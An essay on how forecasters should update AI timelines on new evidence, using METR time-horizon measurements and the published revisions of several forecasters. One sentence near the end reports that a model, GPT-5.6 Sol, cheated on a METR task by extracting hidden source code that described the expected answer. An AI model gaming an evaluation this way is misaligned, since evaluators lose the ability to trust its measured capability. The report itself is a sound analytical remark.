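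Yudkowsky has since made the point more strongly in a Facebook post, contrasting people who update slowly in predictable directions with a sane person, whose beliefs follow a "random epistemic walk". Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replies that the rule constrains only the average of one's future estimates. Lewis imagines a forecaster in January 2022 who thinks Emmanuel Macron has a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Good news for Macron might raise this to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. The expected change is zero if good news is twice as likely as bad, which is reasonable for a candidate who is ahead. If Macron does go on to win, the forecaster's estimate will probably have risen in a series of small steps.

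### Forecasters who look wrong in hindsight

A forecaster whose estimate has shortened after every release for two years may be rational, even if they look inattentive. In research on interest rates, *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) shows that perfectly rational forecasters can make errors in the same direction for decades.

The economists studied professional forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from 1981 to 2019. Forecasts made four quarters ahead were on average 0.7 percentage points too high. When forecasters revised a prediction, they also tended to revise it too little. Economists have usually blamed such patterns on forecasters' irrationality or poor information.

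Farmer and colleagues instead simulated forecasters who follow Bayes' rule exactly but don't know how interest rates behave. In the simulation, the rate is the sum of a lasting component, which drifts without returning to a normal level, and a temporary component, which fades. The forecasters have to learn from real data, starting in 1951, how much of each change will last and how quickly the rest will fade. The economists searched for the starting beliefs that would best reproduce real forecasters' errors. These beliefs were fairly broad, and plausible for 1951, when American interest rates had long been stable outside wartime.

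A search like this can fit almost anything, so a further test matters more. The economists simulated 500 histories, each nearly 70 years long, in which they knew how long changes really lasted. Simulated forecasters who began by underestimating this made the same errors as the real ones, and still underestimated it by a wide margin at the end. Those who began by overestimating it made the opposite errors. When starting beliefs were centred on the true value, the errors largely disappeared.

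None of this breaks conservation of expected evidence. The average change is zero across all the worlds the forecaster considers possible, but in the one real world the evidence keeps favoring the same conclusion. A forecaster who in 2024 thought doubling times of seven months and four months equally likely would have given even odds to revisions towards each. If four months was correct, the revisions mostly went towards four, and the record now looks as if the forecaster was repeatedly too slow to update. Farmer and colleagues stress that their simulated forecasters can't use past errors to do better, because they have already learned all they can from the data.

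So a run of revisions in one direction doesn't show whether a forecaster is rational or sluggish, since both can produce one. Lewis proposes checking many forecasts together to see whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. People who claim to have been ahead of the consensus need the same check. Suppose the consensus correctly gives ten events a 90% chance each, and someone else gives them all 99%. Nine of the ten happen, and each time the consensus seems to move towards the bolder forecaster. But the bolder forecaster has a worse Brier score, which measures the squared error of probabilities (0.196 against 0.180, where lower is better).

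Slow learning seems to excuse AI forecasters only up to a point. Farmer and colleagues say learning is quick when a variable's fluctuations are steady in size and soon fade, and by that standard the recent slope of the time horizon seems fairly easy to learn. From the same starting point, a horizon that doubles every four months will be 2.4 times as long after one year as one that doubles every seven months, and nearly six times as long after two. A difference of that size may not be clear from one model's score, but it should be clear from two years of models. Anyone who still assumes a seven-month doubling time in late 2026, and is still surprised by each release, has been slow to learn the trend.

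It is much harder to learn whether the present slope will last into the 2030s. Reasoning models may have raised the rate of progress permanently or for only a few years, and the releases so far fit either possibility. Interest-rate forecasters have much the same problem separating lasting changes from temporary ones. Reasonable people could therefore keep revising their long-range estimates in one direction for years.

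### The arrival date and the remaining wait

"Timelines have shortened" can mean that the milestone is expected on an earlier date, or only that less time is left. The no-news argument is about the date, which doesn't move while growth stays on trend, even though the wait gets shorter. A forecaster who says "three years" in January 2027 and again in January 2028 has therefore moved the date from 2030 to 2031, as if the year's releases had fallen below the trend.

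The wait shrinks like this only if the milestone depends on steady growth. Other forecasters expect a sudden breakthrough that could happen at any time, and for them an uneventful year is itself evidence. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves* (2022) works out the simplest case, in which the event is equally likely at every moment until it happens. If p is the probability that it won't happen before the deadline, then after some time has passed without it

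new probability of no event = p^(time left ÷ original time)

A forecaster who gives a breakthrough a 40% chance within five years starts with a 60% chance of no breakthrough (p = 0.6). After one year without it, the probability of no breakthrough by the deadline is 0.6 to the power 4/5, or 66%, so the chance of a breakthrough has fallen to 34%. This fall was predictable but not certain, because there was a 10% chance that the breakthrough would come during the year and raise the estimate to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average to the original 40%. As long as no breakthrough happens, the median wait stays at 6.8 years, so the median date moves a year later every year.

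Median dates can also mislead because conservation of expected evidence applies to probabilities and averages but not to medians. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the trend will last and bring the milestone in 2030, and a 40% chance that it will fail and delay the milestone until 2050, the median is 2030. The next release has an 80% chance of being on trend, which would raise the 60% to 70%, and a 20% chance of falling short, which would lower it to 20%. Weighted by their chances, these average to 60%. But the median would stay at 2030 after an on-trend release and jump to 2050 after a miss, so on average it moves four years later. The average arrival date is 2038 now, and would be 2036 after an on-trend release and 2046 after a miss, which again average to 2038. An on-trend release therefore brings the average date forward by two years but leaves the median unchanged.

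## How a continued trend can lengthen, shorten or leave an estimate

The forecasters in the examples so far have mostly weighed whether the trend will hold or fail. Many real forecasters also think progress may soon rise above the trend line. An on-trend release is evidence against both a stall and an acceleration. A lower chance of a stall shortens the estimate and a lower chance of acceleration lengthens it, so the net effect depends on how much probability the forecaster had given to each.

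### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that progress is about to do one of three things:

| Progress is about to | Chance that the next release is on trend | Milestone within 3 years | Milestone within 8 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stall | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| Stay steady | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| Accelerate | 30% | 70% | 95% |

Four forecasters accept every number in this table and disagree only about which row is likely to be true. One is undecided and gives a 25% chance to a stall, 50% to steady growth and 25% to acceleration. This forecaster therefore gives an on-trend release a probability of 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 55%. After seeing one, the forecaster raises the probability of steady growth to 0.4 ÷ 0.55, about 73%, and lowers the other two to just under 14% each.

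The undecided forecaster originally gave the milestone a 22.5% chance of being reached within three years (0.5 × 10% + 0.25 × 70%). With the new weights, that chance falls to 17%. By the same calculation, the chance of it being reached within eight years rises from 61% to 65%.

| Forecaster | Stall / steady / acceleration before | After | Within 3 years | Within 8 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
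| Undecided | 25 / 50 / 25 | 14 / 73 / 14 | 22.5% → 17% | 61% → 65% |
| Expects a stall | 60 / 35 / 5 | 38 / 59 / 3 | 7% → 8% | 35% → 48% |
| Expects acceleration | 5 / 35 / 60 | 3 / 59 / 38 | 46% → 32% | 82% → 78% |
| Trusts the line | 1 / 98 / 1 | 0.4 / 99.2 / 0.4 | 10.5% → 10.2% | 69.7% → 69.9% |

All four forecasters saw the same model and reasoned correctly. The one who expected a stall now thinks the milestone is closer, the one who expected acceleration thinks it is further away, and the one who expected the trend to continue has barely changed their estimate. The undecided forecaster raised the probability of arrival between three and eight years from now from 39% to 48%, and lowered the probabilities of both earlier and later arrival, so their timelines didn't simply shorten or lengthen.

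A continued trend moves each estimate towards the one the forecaster would hold if they were certain of steady growth. In this example, those estimates are 10% for three years and 70% for eight, so a three-year estimate above 10% falls and one below 10% rises.

The shortcut relies on a stall and an acceleration being equally likely to produce an on-trend release. They may not be, because a slowdown can take several models to show. If a stall has a 50% chance of producing an on-trend release instead of 30%, the undecided forecaster's eight-year figure falls from 61.3% to 60.6% instead of rising, and the three-year figure falls to 15%.

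The three-year figure falls, by conservation of expected evidence, because the forecaster had already allowed for some chance of a much better model. If a release above the trend has a 2% chance under a stall, 10% under steady growth and 65% under acceleration, it would have raised the undecided forecaster's figure from 22.5% to 55%. A release below the trend would have lowered it to 6%.

A second on-trend release has less effect than the first. The first lowered the undecided forecaster's three-year figure by nearly six points, to 17%. The second lowers it to 13% and raises the eight-year figure from 65% to 68%. A third moves them to 11% and 69%. The figures approach 10% and 70%, which are those of someone who trusts the trend line. As the forecaster comes to trust it too, they learn less from each new model that matches it.

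This calculation also assumes that, under each hypothesis, each release is an independent test. If a company builds two models on the same foundation a few months apart, they are closer to one test repeated, so the second should count for even less.

### If the acceleration comes later

The most questionable number in the example is the 30% chance of an on-trend release under acceleration. It suits a forecaster who expects the next model to jump above the trend. But many forecasters who believe in acceleration expect it only after AI can do much longer tasks. For them, an on-trend release today is about as likely under acceleration as under steady growth.

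In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then surpasses people at every intellectual task, all within 2027. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the project's Eli Lifland recalled that the forecasting model behind the scenario gave a 45% probability to exponential growth in the time horizon, 45% to faster-than-exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. Lifland's version of the group's later model gives about 90% to faster-than-exponential growth.

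Lifland's main argument is that the doublings must eventually speed up if AI is going to beat the best people at nearly every task, however long. Such an AI's success rate would never drop below 50%, so its time horizon would be infinite, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. Lifland also thinks that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, while going from 100-year to 500-year tasks requires few, because an AI that can do a 100-year task can already plan, notice its mistakes and change course.

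Neither argument depends on the latest model's score. Lifland told AXRP that the belief in eventual acceleration is not very sensitive to past data, and that using the recent speedup to support it can feel like cheating, although the forecasting model does give some weight to fitting the past. METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument for eventual acceleration, but warns that the AI Futures Project's forecasts are highly sensitive to exactly how fast the growth will be, and that there is little data on this.

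The data are of little help because an accelerating trend at first looks much like one with a constant doubling time. Suppose the horizon doubles in the next four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, which add up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 40 months, at which point the horizon is infinite. After one year, the horizon is only about 1.3 times as long as it would be with a constant four-month doubling time. METR's interval for a single model often spans a factor of two in each direction, so nobody could see the difference in one release. After two years the ratio is about 6.5, which should be visible. If each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last, the horizon takes about 11 years to become infinite, and the difference takes much longer to become visible.

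(Lifland's model measures progress against the computing power and algorithmic improvements that go into AI, and not against the calendar. If companies can't keep increasing these as fast as they do now, growth on the calendar could slow even while the underlying curve bends upward.)

Suppose that, in the example, acceleration is as likely as steady growth to produce an on-trend release, at 80%. The undecided forecaster's three-year figure now rises after the release, from 22.5% to 27%, and the eight-year figure rises from 61% to 71%. A late acceleration would probably make arrival within three years less likely than the 70% in the table, but even at 40% the three-year figure rises, from 15% to 18%. The effect of an on-trend release therefore depends on when a forecaster expects acceleration. If they expect it in the next model, the release should lengthen their estimate. If they expect it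 in 2029, the release mostly makes a stall less likely and should shorten their estimate.

### The dispute over METR's first trend line

Forecasters had an argument of this kind in the spring of 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR's first time horizon paper, put the best models' horizon at around 50 minutes. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, the long-run rate, AI would have an even chance of completing month-long software tasks in about four and a half years. At the faster rate since 2024, with a doubling about every four months, it would take two and a half years.

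The software entrepreneur Steve Newman thought many readers had misread METR's paper as a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. He took AGI to mean AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote ones. The paper's time horizon was for 50% success, and the horizon for 80% success was only a fifth as long. METR had also asked outside contractors to repeat jobs that its own staff had done, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long because they didn't know the context. Newman therefore multiplied the required horizon by five for reliability and by ten for context. Reaching a horizon 50 times as long would take 5.6 more doublings, or more than three extra years. Newman thought the paper was little help in predicting AGI, except as evidence that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong.

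One reader replied that the contractors' handicap should shrink as tasks get longer. Someone new to a project may spend most of an hour-long task getting familiar with the project, but not most of a month-long one. On that view, the correction for context is perhaps a factor of two to four and adds much less to the timeline.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that METR's paper could have been evidence for longer or shorter timelines, depending on its results. If METR had found that AI was 20 years from completing month-long tasks, many people would have lengthened their timelines. By conservation of expected evidence, those people had to shorten them on learning that the figure was about five years, and perhaps only two and a half. Greenblatt added that someone who had expected an even steeper trend could reasonably lengthen their timelines.

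Newman and Greenblatt turned out to agree on a good deal. Newman calculated that even with doublings every three to four months, AI would need about two years to reach month-long tasks and then plausibly a few more years to reach AGI, which pointed to 2029 or later. Greenblatt accepted that this was evidence against very early arrival, and that anyone whose median was 2027 should have moved it later.

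Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, had given AGI a 50% chance by 2027. In another reply, a forecaster with their own timelines model wrote that he should go a bit lower and that anyone at 10% or less should probably go up. The forecaster was at 20% to 25% and expected to stay there. This matches the pattern in the table and suggests that the forecaster thought METR's trend implied a chance of roughly 20% to 25% by 2027.

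Another participant shortened their timelines after seeing an early version of METR's results that showed only the recent, faster doubling. When they saw METR's slower trend line through all the models since 2019, they reversed most of that change.

It is harder to tell how much METR's line changed published forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, the month before METR's paper, mainly because of a different argument. Kokotajlo did later recall feeling slightly relieved by METR's graph. Lifland's median moved earlier, from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031 in April 2025. Lifland attributes this to the group's own timelines model, one version of which extrapolated the time horizon.

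### GPT-5 and the August 2025 revisions

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a better test because some forecasters had written down what they expected. A few weeks before the release, Greenblatt predicted a 50% time horizon of 2.75 hours. Greenblatt started from o3, OpenAI's previous leading model, which had a horizon of about an hour and a half. Horizons had recently been doubling every four months, so a model released four months after o3 would have a horizon of about three hours. Greenblatt lowered that slightly because other recent models had disappointed.

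Greenblatt also said in advance that a horizon of more than six hours, two doublings above o3, would be a surprise and would mean that progress was fast and likely to stay fast. A result below the trend would be much harder to recognise, because METR's tests can barely distinguish a two-hour horizon from a three-hour one.

METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% interval from one hour to four and a half hours. Leaving out failures caused by faults in the tests would have raised it to 2 hours 41 minutes, almost exactly Greenblatt's figure. Whether GPT-5 was on trend depended on which trend line was used. Four months of growth from o3's more precise figure of 1 hour 32 minutes gives 2 hours 17 minutes with a seven-month doubling time and just over three hours with a four-month one, both within METR's interval.

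GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, far below the steepest well-known curve. That curve, from a graph published with *AI 2027*, reached four hours by the end of 2025. One commenter called the result strong evidence against faster-than-exponential growth. A member of the *AI 2027* team answered that the graph was a simplification and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full model's path to superhuman coding in March 2027, although progress did seem slower than in the scenario.

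Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research then revised two probabilities for the same milestone, AI that can fully automate AI research and development:

| Full automation of AI R&D | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

Both figures fell, as they do for the forecaster in the example who expects acceleration. Greenblatt moved ten percentage points of probability out of the years before 2029. Half went to 2029 through 2032, raising that period's share from 25% to 30%, and half went to 2033 or later.

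At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought companies might greatly scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and get much larger training runs to work. A time horizon of eight hours by August would have been consistent with that. Companies did scale up both, but no very large jump followed. The horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run, and o3 alone might explain the faster growth.

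Greenblatt lowered the 2029 figure after working backwards through the steps to full automation. Greenblatt wanted to see 80% success on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which would require doublings every 96 days, and now put the chance of this at only about 25%. Going from there to an AI that could do all of a research engineer's work would probably take more than a year, with a median of about two. Automating the rest of AI research might take another three to eighteen months. Greenblatt expected doublings about every 170 days for the next two years, and concluded that full automation before 2028 would now probably require a breakthrough that pushed progress above the trend.

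Greenblatt granted that the same evidence could support a higher figure for 2033. Progress on or slightly above the trend made it less likely that AI was about to level off after GPT-4, and more reasonable to extend METR's line for several years. For Greenblatt, this didn't outweigh the absence of the unusually fast progress that had seemed quite plausible in January. A forecaster who had given less weight to acceleration and more weight to a stall could accept all of Greenblatt's evidence and raise the 2033 figure.

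The revision also depends on how likely a modest score from GPT-5 would have been if progress were accelerating. A reader of the Redwood Research post asked whether it put too much weight on one model. OpenAI might have wanted a small, cheap model that matched its competitors while it kept working on something better. If so, a modest score was fairly likely even under acceleration, and the estimate should have fallen less. Greenblatt had more evidence than one release, though, because he also used several months of other companies' models.

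Kokotajlo agreed that estimates should move later. According to the AI Futures Project, his median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2029 that August, after a conversation with Greenblatt. The two still disagreed about early acceleration. Greenblatt gave a 10% to 15% chance that growth would speed up enough to double the average pace before AI reached 80% success on month-long tasks, while Kokotajlo gave about 35%.

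Greenblatt expected acceleration to matter eventually, but mostly beyond that point. People seem to need fully general skills for projects of a few months, and Greenblatt expected AI to acquire such skills later than people do. So GPT-5 was evidence against a sudden jump in 2025, but much weaker evidence against the later acceleration Greenblatt still expected.

That summer, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) said that AI capabilities might recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend. This is compatible with Greenblatt's longer timeline, because METR compared 2025 with the years since 2019 and Greenblatt with a hoped-for burst of progress.

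Some revisions that summer had causes other than the trend. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 in July, before GPT-5 came out, because of corrections to the timelines model and because of "downlift", presumably METR's finding that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools.

### What Claude Opus 4.5 did to the verdicts

OpenAI released another on-trend model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and described the model as a low-risk incremental improvement. A forecaster who had already revised after GPT-5 had little reason to do so again, because the new model came from the same company, was similar to GPT-5, and had an interval consistent with either a stall or a doubling.

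Some people had begun to see a slowdown by then. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1 hour 53 minutes that autumn, below GPT-5, one commenter thought it fitted their prediction that growth in the time horizon would soon level off, but added that this was only one data point and that they might soon be proven wrong. Another replied that the two models came from different companies, and that Anthropic's models had been behind OpenAI's on this test for months.

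Claude Opus 4.5 came out before the end of November. METR originally estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes, as quoted in AXRP's *47* (2026), and later raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes using a revised task set. The original estimate is comparable with GPT-5's because both come from the older tasks. If horizons had doubled every 170 days from GPT-5's level, as Greenblatt expected, they would have reached about 3 hours 35 minutes by Opus 4.5's release, or 4 hours 15 minutes if they had doubled every four months.

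Opus 4.5 was above Greenblatt's line and close to the faster one. The undecided forecaster was at 17% for three years after one on-trend release. That figure falls to 13% if Opus 4.5 counts as a second on-trend release and rises to 42% if it counts as above the trend. METR's error bars were unusually wide for this model, and it did much better at 50% success than at 80%, so a careful forecaster would have ended up somewhere between 13% and 42%.

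The figure could rebound quickly, but that doesn't make lowering it in August a mistake. After the first on-trend release, the undecided forecaster still gave acceleration a nearly 14% chance, which was high enough for one strong result to make it a serious possibility again. Greenblatt likewise still gave automation by the start of 2029 a 15% chance. A model that doubles GPT-5's horizon in under four months is harder to reconcile with the commenter's view that growth was levelling off.

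In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's published medians were December 2030 for Kokotajlo, up to a year later than in August, and 2035 for Lifland, unchanged since November. Kokotajlo's forecast moved earlier only in the spring, with the revision that moved the Automated Coder forecast up to mid 2028.

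## Forecasters who did not know the trend or did not fully trust it

The forecasters in the worked example all knew the trend line and disagreed only about how long it would last. Many people who react to a new model have never seen the line. Others know it but forecast slower growth than it implies, because they doubt the recent pace will continue. The no-news argument applies only to people who know the line and base their estimates directly on it.

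The same person can rely on one trend and discount another. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for both main curves, the ECI and the time horizon. The ECI record was 154 and had been rising 15.5 points a year, and Cotra extended that line to a median forecast of 169 for the end of 2026. For the time horizon, Cotra chose a median well below what the latest doublings implied. An on-trend model therefore gave little reason to change the ECI forecast but could justify raising the time-horizon forecast.

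### Seeing the curve for the first time

METR's chart is often the first evidence of fast progress that people see. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, who called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

Suppose a newcomer in February 2026 last tried AI a year ago. They think models can do about an hour's work and that this doubles every year, so they expect a horizon of 2,000 hours after 11 doublings, in early 2037. Then they see the chart, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and the horizon doubling about every four months. The remaining 7.4 doublings at that rate take two and a half years, which moves their estimate to the summer of 2028. Learning only the current horizon would have moved it to mid-2033, and learning the faster doubling rate moves it the other five years.

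After this revision, a model with a 24-hour horizon in June is no reason to move the date again. But a newcomer who notices only the newest point, and still assumes one doubling a year, will be surprised by it and move their date from mid-2033 to late 2032. They will then move it another eight months earlier every time the horizon doubles on schedule. These changes are all parts of one revision that the newcomer could have made in February, although each seems to come from the latest model.

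News reports tend to encourage the slow version because they concentrate on the newest data point. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described growing panic over that month's results. It also said that AI gets twice as good roughly every seven months, but the doubling is in the length of the tasks AI can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that multiplying this length by the same factor is not always equally hard. For AI models, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That could explain some of the growth up to early 2025, but not the growth since, which has all been above one hour.

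### Why the newcomer saw this curve

A newcomer should also ask why somebody chose to show them this chart. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that AI is improving this fast at most office work, and an 80% chance that it is doing so only in a few areas such as programming. If someone had picked a test at random, the chance of seeing a steep curve might have been 90% in the first case and 20% in the second. Seeing one would then raise the probability of the first case from 20% to 53%.

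But people share the most striking chart they can find. A steep chart would therefore have perhaps a 99% chance of reaching the newcomer if progress is broad and a 90% chance if it is narrow, since progress in programming alone would produce one. Seeing it would raise the newcomer's probability that progress is broad only from 20% to 22%. This selection effect is a strong objection to treating the chart as evidence about office work in general.

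The objection that the chart became famous only because of a lucky run of fast models is weaker when the chart is used as evidence about programming. After METR first published the line in March 2025, the time horizon grew faster than the original seven-month doubling time implied. If luck were the only reason for the chart's fame, later models should have fallen back below the line.

The newcomer needs separate evidence about other kinds of work, and that evidence is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

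*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models in METR's November 2026 update had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The gap is widest in Naam's comparison for 1 September. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while Naam's central estimates from real research work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Anthropic has not released data of the same quality, so its models could be further ahead, though probably not by enough to close the gap.

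So the newcomer should still make one large revision for programming milestones, and a smaller, less certain one for milestones that depend on judgment or other kinds of work. They may reasonably revise in stages while checking all this, but the timing should depend on what they learn about the curve, not on the companies' release dates.

### Cotra's forecast and Claude Opus 4.6

When Cotra made the January forecast, the longest horizon METR had measured was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast was for the end of the year, thirteen months after that model's release. Over those thirteen months, the horizon would grow to about 17 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 46 hours if it doubled every four. Cotra's median was 24 hours, which is closer to the slower trend and implies a doubling time of 5.6 months.

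Cotra's 80th percentile was 40 hours, below the 46 hours that the four-month rate implied, so the forecast implied less than a 20% chance that the recent pace would continue. Others close to the data were about as cautious. In a rough poll of METR's staff, respondents gave on average a 68% chance that the longest reported horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours.

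Opus 4.6 came out in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Measured in doublings, the increase was already more than half the growth Cotra had forecast for the whole period.

The result was weak evidence about the slope. On METR's revised tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. By the time Opus 4.6 came out, a seven-month doubling time would have raised this to 6.8 hours and a four-month one to 8.2. The interval around Opus 4.6's score includes both. If the measurement could be wrong by a factor of about 3.5 in either direction, as the width of the interval suggests, the score of 12 hours favours the faster rate by only about 1.24 to 1. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should have raised their probability of the faster one from 50% to 55%.

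The level mattered much more for a forecast about December. If the horizon was really 12 hours, even doubling every seven months would take it to 32 hours in ten months. It would end the year at 24 hours only if it doubled just once in that time.

Cotra looked at the tasks themselves rather than taking the 12 hours literally. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person many weeks or months, although these projects were unusually well specified. Cotra concluded that agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks by December, and raised the guess to over 100 hours.

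Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling every 3.3 months. That is slower than the 89-day doubling time METR had just reported for models since 2024, which would give nearly 130 hours in the same period. Cotra had discounted the fast trend in January but was now more or less relying on it.

Cotra had another reason for expecting long horizons. Few months-long software projects are indivisible, and human teams routinely split them up. An AI that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might therefore handle much larger projects by dividing them among many copies of itself. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But if it works even partly, horizons could start to grow faster than the past trend.

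Cotra more than quadrupled the time horizon forecast but ended up with about the same probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year. In January, Cotra had put that probability at 10%, which other forecasters thought a bit high. After Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that 10% felt about right again, because full automation also needs research judgment and creativity, at which AI still seemed worse than human researchers.

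#### Comparing the forecasts with METR's November figure

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Cotra's January forecast was for the longest horizon METR would report by the end of the year, so read literally, it has been fairly accurate so far. The reported 27 hours is close to the forecast's median of 24 and far below the new guess of over 100.

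The 27 hours comes from new, harder tasks. Cotra's guess of over 100 hours was for the sorts of software tasks in METR's old set, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable, so nobody can score the second forecast directly. A fair conversion would need the same model's horizon on both sets. If Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours on the old tasks, had one of 3 hours on the new tasks, then at the same ratio 27 hours on the new tasks would correspond to about 108 on the old ones.

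A rougher method uses only the new doubling time. Nearly eleven months separate Opus 4.6's release from the end of December, enough for three doublings at 3.6 months each, which would raise the horizon from 12 hours to 96. Starting from the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, gives 42 hours. This assumes that the horizon grew as fast on the old kind of task as on the new kind. If it did, Cotra's January median was too low for the tasks it was based on, and the revised guess was about right.

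Differences in scoring make the comparison even harder. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons in METR's older data by 28% to 47%. The same correction would raise 27 hours to between 35 and 40. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the old tasks in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Forecasters can't use a test this sensitive to scoring rules to decide between estimates of 24 and 40 hours.

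### The AI Futures Project's shorter doubling times

The AI Futures Project had discounted the fast trend by almost the same amount as Cotra. Until its update for the first quarter of 2026, both Kokotajlo and Lifland used a median doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo then cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

Kokotajlo and colleagues give three reasons for the cut. METR's revised task set showed a faster trend than the old one, new models continued the fast trend that began in 2024, and the group had analysed the existing data further. Only the second reason concerns new releases, namely Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6.

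Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and Automated Coder requires three years of human work, or about 6,000 hours. That is 12.6 doublings. If every doubling takes equally long, the wait is:

| Doubling time | Wait for a three-year horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 5.5 months | 69 months |
| 4.5 months | 56 months |
| 4 months | 50 months |

The change in slope therefore moves the date about 19 months earlier for Kokotajlo and 12 or 13 months earlier for Lifland. Kokotajlo's published median moved by a similar amount, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by more, from early 2032 to mid-2030.

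The match for Kokotajlo is partly a coincidence, because he also lowered the required level. The group's forecasting model usually makes later doublings faster than earlier ones, which is why a median of late 2029 was possible even though 69 months from February 2026 would be late 2031.

The three new models probably explain only part of the cut in the estimated doubling time, and METR's remeasurement of older models probably explains much of the rest. A 5.5-month doubling time is the average of four months and seven, so one can treat it as a 50% chance of each. If each new model's result were 1.24 times as likely under the four-month rate as under the seven-month rate, as Opus 4.6's was in the calculation above, the three together would raise the probability of the four-month rate to 66% and lower the average doubling time only to about 5 months. Each result would have to be twice as likely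 under the four-month rate to lower the average to 4.3 months, which is between Lifland's new figure and Kokotajlo's.

Someone who discounts a trend is right to revise after each of several releases in a row, unlike the newcomer, but each revision should be smaller than the last, as with the undecided forecaster. When each release is twice as likely if the trend holds as if it doesn't, the first brings the expected date about six months closer, the second about five months and the third about three. If the revisions stay the same size, the forecaster is probably still assuming the old slope and correcting only the level.

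(The group shortened its estimates much further in November, mainly because of METR's findings about the pace of progress inside Anthropic.)

### Whether the discount was a mistake

In January 2026, forecasters had good reasons not to trust the fast trend completely. METR had noted a possible speedup in its first report, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, only six data points supported it. Opus 4.5, the newest model, did little to make the trend estimate more precise. METR gave its horizon a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and stressed that it meant the error bars to be taken seriously. Nine months earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been about one hour. Starting from that figure, a seven-month doubling time predicts 2.4 hours for Opus 4.5 and a four-month doubling time predicts 4.8 hours, both well inside the interval.

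The analysis had errors too. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. Mistakes of that kind make a trend look steeper than it is.

There was also a reason to expect a slowdown. The essay attributes much of the fast growth to reinforcement learning. When this training used only a small share of a company's computing power, the company could increase it many times over at modest cost. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power. The essay's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, and in its slowdown scenario, doubling times returned to seven months by the end of 2026.

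A year earlier, Cotra had forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025 and overestimated progress on nearly all of them, so choosing a median below the fast trend was a natural correction.

However, other evidence besides Opus 4.5 also pointed to faster growth. By August 2025, Greenblatt had estimated that year's doubling time at about four and a half months, and the ECI had sped up as well. A forecaster who took all this seriously could still have chosen a median of 24 hours, since the slowdown argument was plausible and nobody knew when it would apply. But it is hard to justify giving the recent pace less than a one-in-five chance of lasting another year. Cotra's median was reasonably cautious, but the upper end of the range was too low.

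The 5.5-month doubling time is easier to defend because the AI Futures Project was forecasting several years ahead. A slowdown in 2027 would hardly affect a forecast for December 2026, but it could delay a milestone in 2029 or 2030 by a year or more.

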